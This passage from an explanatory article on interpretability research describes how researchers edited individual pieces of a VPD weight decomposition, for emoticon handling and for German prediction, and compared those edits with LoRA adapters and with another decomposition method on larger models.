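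For comparison, the researchers trained *LoRA* adapters, which add a small trained matrix to the original weights, to produce the same change. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text in general. Compared with the manual edit, adapters trained on 10 examples balanced the intended change against side effects better near the emoticons but worse on general text. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. The manual edit was the first the researchers tried, but they also picked a task for which the decomposition had unusually specific pieces.

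The edit shows that the piece's reading direction separates emoticons from other uses of the same characters. It is weaker evidence of the piece's original function, because the piece now writes a new direction, strong enough to outweigh the five similar pieces. Successful edits can be misleading about where a model stores something. Christensen and Smith found that a model still had a fact about Kobe Bryant after they switched off the whole MLP layer where editing that fact works best.

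One of VPD's developers later tried a more restricted edit on the same model and decomposition, to destroy the model's ability to predict German but preserve its English. Training could only multiply existing pieces by a number, without changing what they read or write. At first, 16 pieces related to German could vary. Automatic labels described 13 of them as responding to foreign text in general and only one as specific to German.

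The German piece is in the value matrix of the last attention layer. Training only its multiplier, with about four tokens of German text, raised the model's cross-entropy on German to 10.8, the level of uniform guessing, while cross-entropy on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 German tokens to do the same. This comparison favors the single piece, because VPD had already used plenty of German text to find it.

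The effects on other languages are more informative. The training objective mistakenly protected only English. The LoRA adapters and the edit to 16 pieces often ruined French, Spanish and Italian along with German. The edit to the single piece barely affected French and Spanish but damaged Italian. The texts that activate this piece suggest that it is not purely German. An adapter confined to the same value matrix still damaged all three languages, so the choice of matrix does not explain the difference.

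Some pieces seem to serve several foreign languages, while another seems to serve mainly one. This time the evidence comes from an intervention, but the best edit reversed the sign of the German piece instead of removing it. A reversed piece pushes the model's predictions the wrong way, so it can ruin German even if the model stores most of its German elsewhere. The result is therefore good evidence that the piece responds selectively to German, but weaker evidence that the model has separate weights for German.

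The experiment also leaves open whether languages share grammatical rules. For example, an experimenter could look for a piece that makes verbs agree with their subjects, remove it and test agreement in both German and English. If the languages share the rule, agreement should fail in both while the model keeps most of its vocabulary in each.

### Larger models

In larger models, researchers have compared decompositions of single matrices rather than traced whole rules. *Weights Read and Write Features* tests its own method and VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Each method used an average of 32 pieces per token.

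One test measures whether the inputs that activate a piece have something in common. A language model is given four examples that activate the piece and one that activates a different piece, and it has to find the odd one out. In the Gemma matrix, the new method scored 62% and VPD scored 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

VPD's pieces in that matrix also tended to be active on the same tokens. For a typical pair of pieces, the tokens that activated both made up 44% of those that activated either, compared with 3% for the new method. This overlap would make shared rules very hard to identify, because if most pieces are active on much of the same text, the fact that days and notes both activate a piece is weak evidence of what it does.

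The paper attributes VPD's difficulty partly to its training signal, which travels back from the model's final output through all the later layers. Adding a loss that compares the matrix's own output with the original improved VPD's pieces, but they remained less interpretable than the new method's. The scoring may also put VPD at a disadvantage, because the paper counts a piece as active whenever its importance is above zero. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's scores on this kind of test improved greatly in their four-layer model when they ignored importances below 0.1.

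Higher scores would not show whether the new method finds the model's own mechanisms, because the test checks which inputs activate a piece, not how removing it changes the output. The new method also omits VPD's losses for random and harmful masks, which its developers found had mixed or negative effects on the pieces. A piece that responds clearly to both days and notes could therefore be one the model doesn't need.
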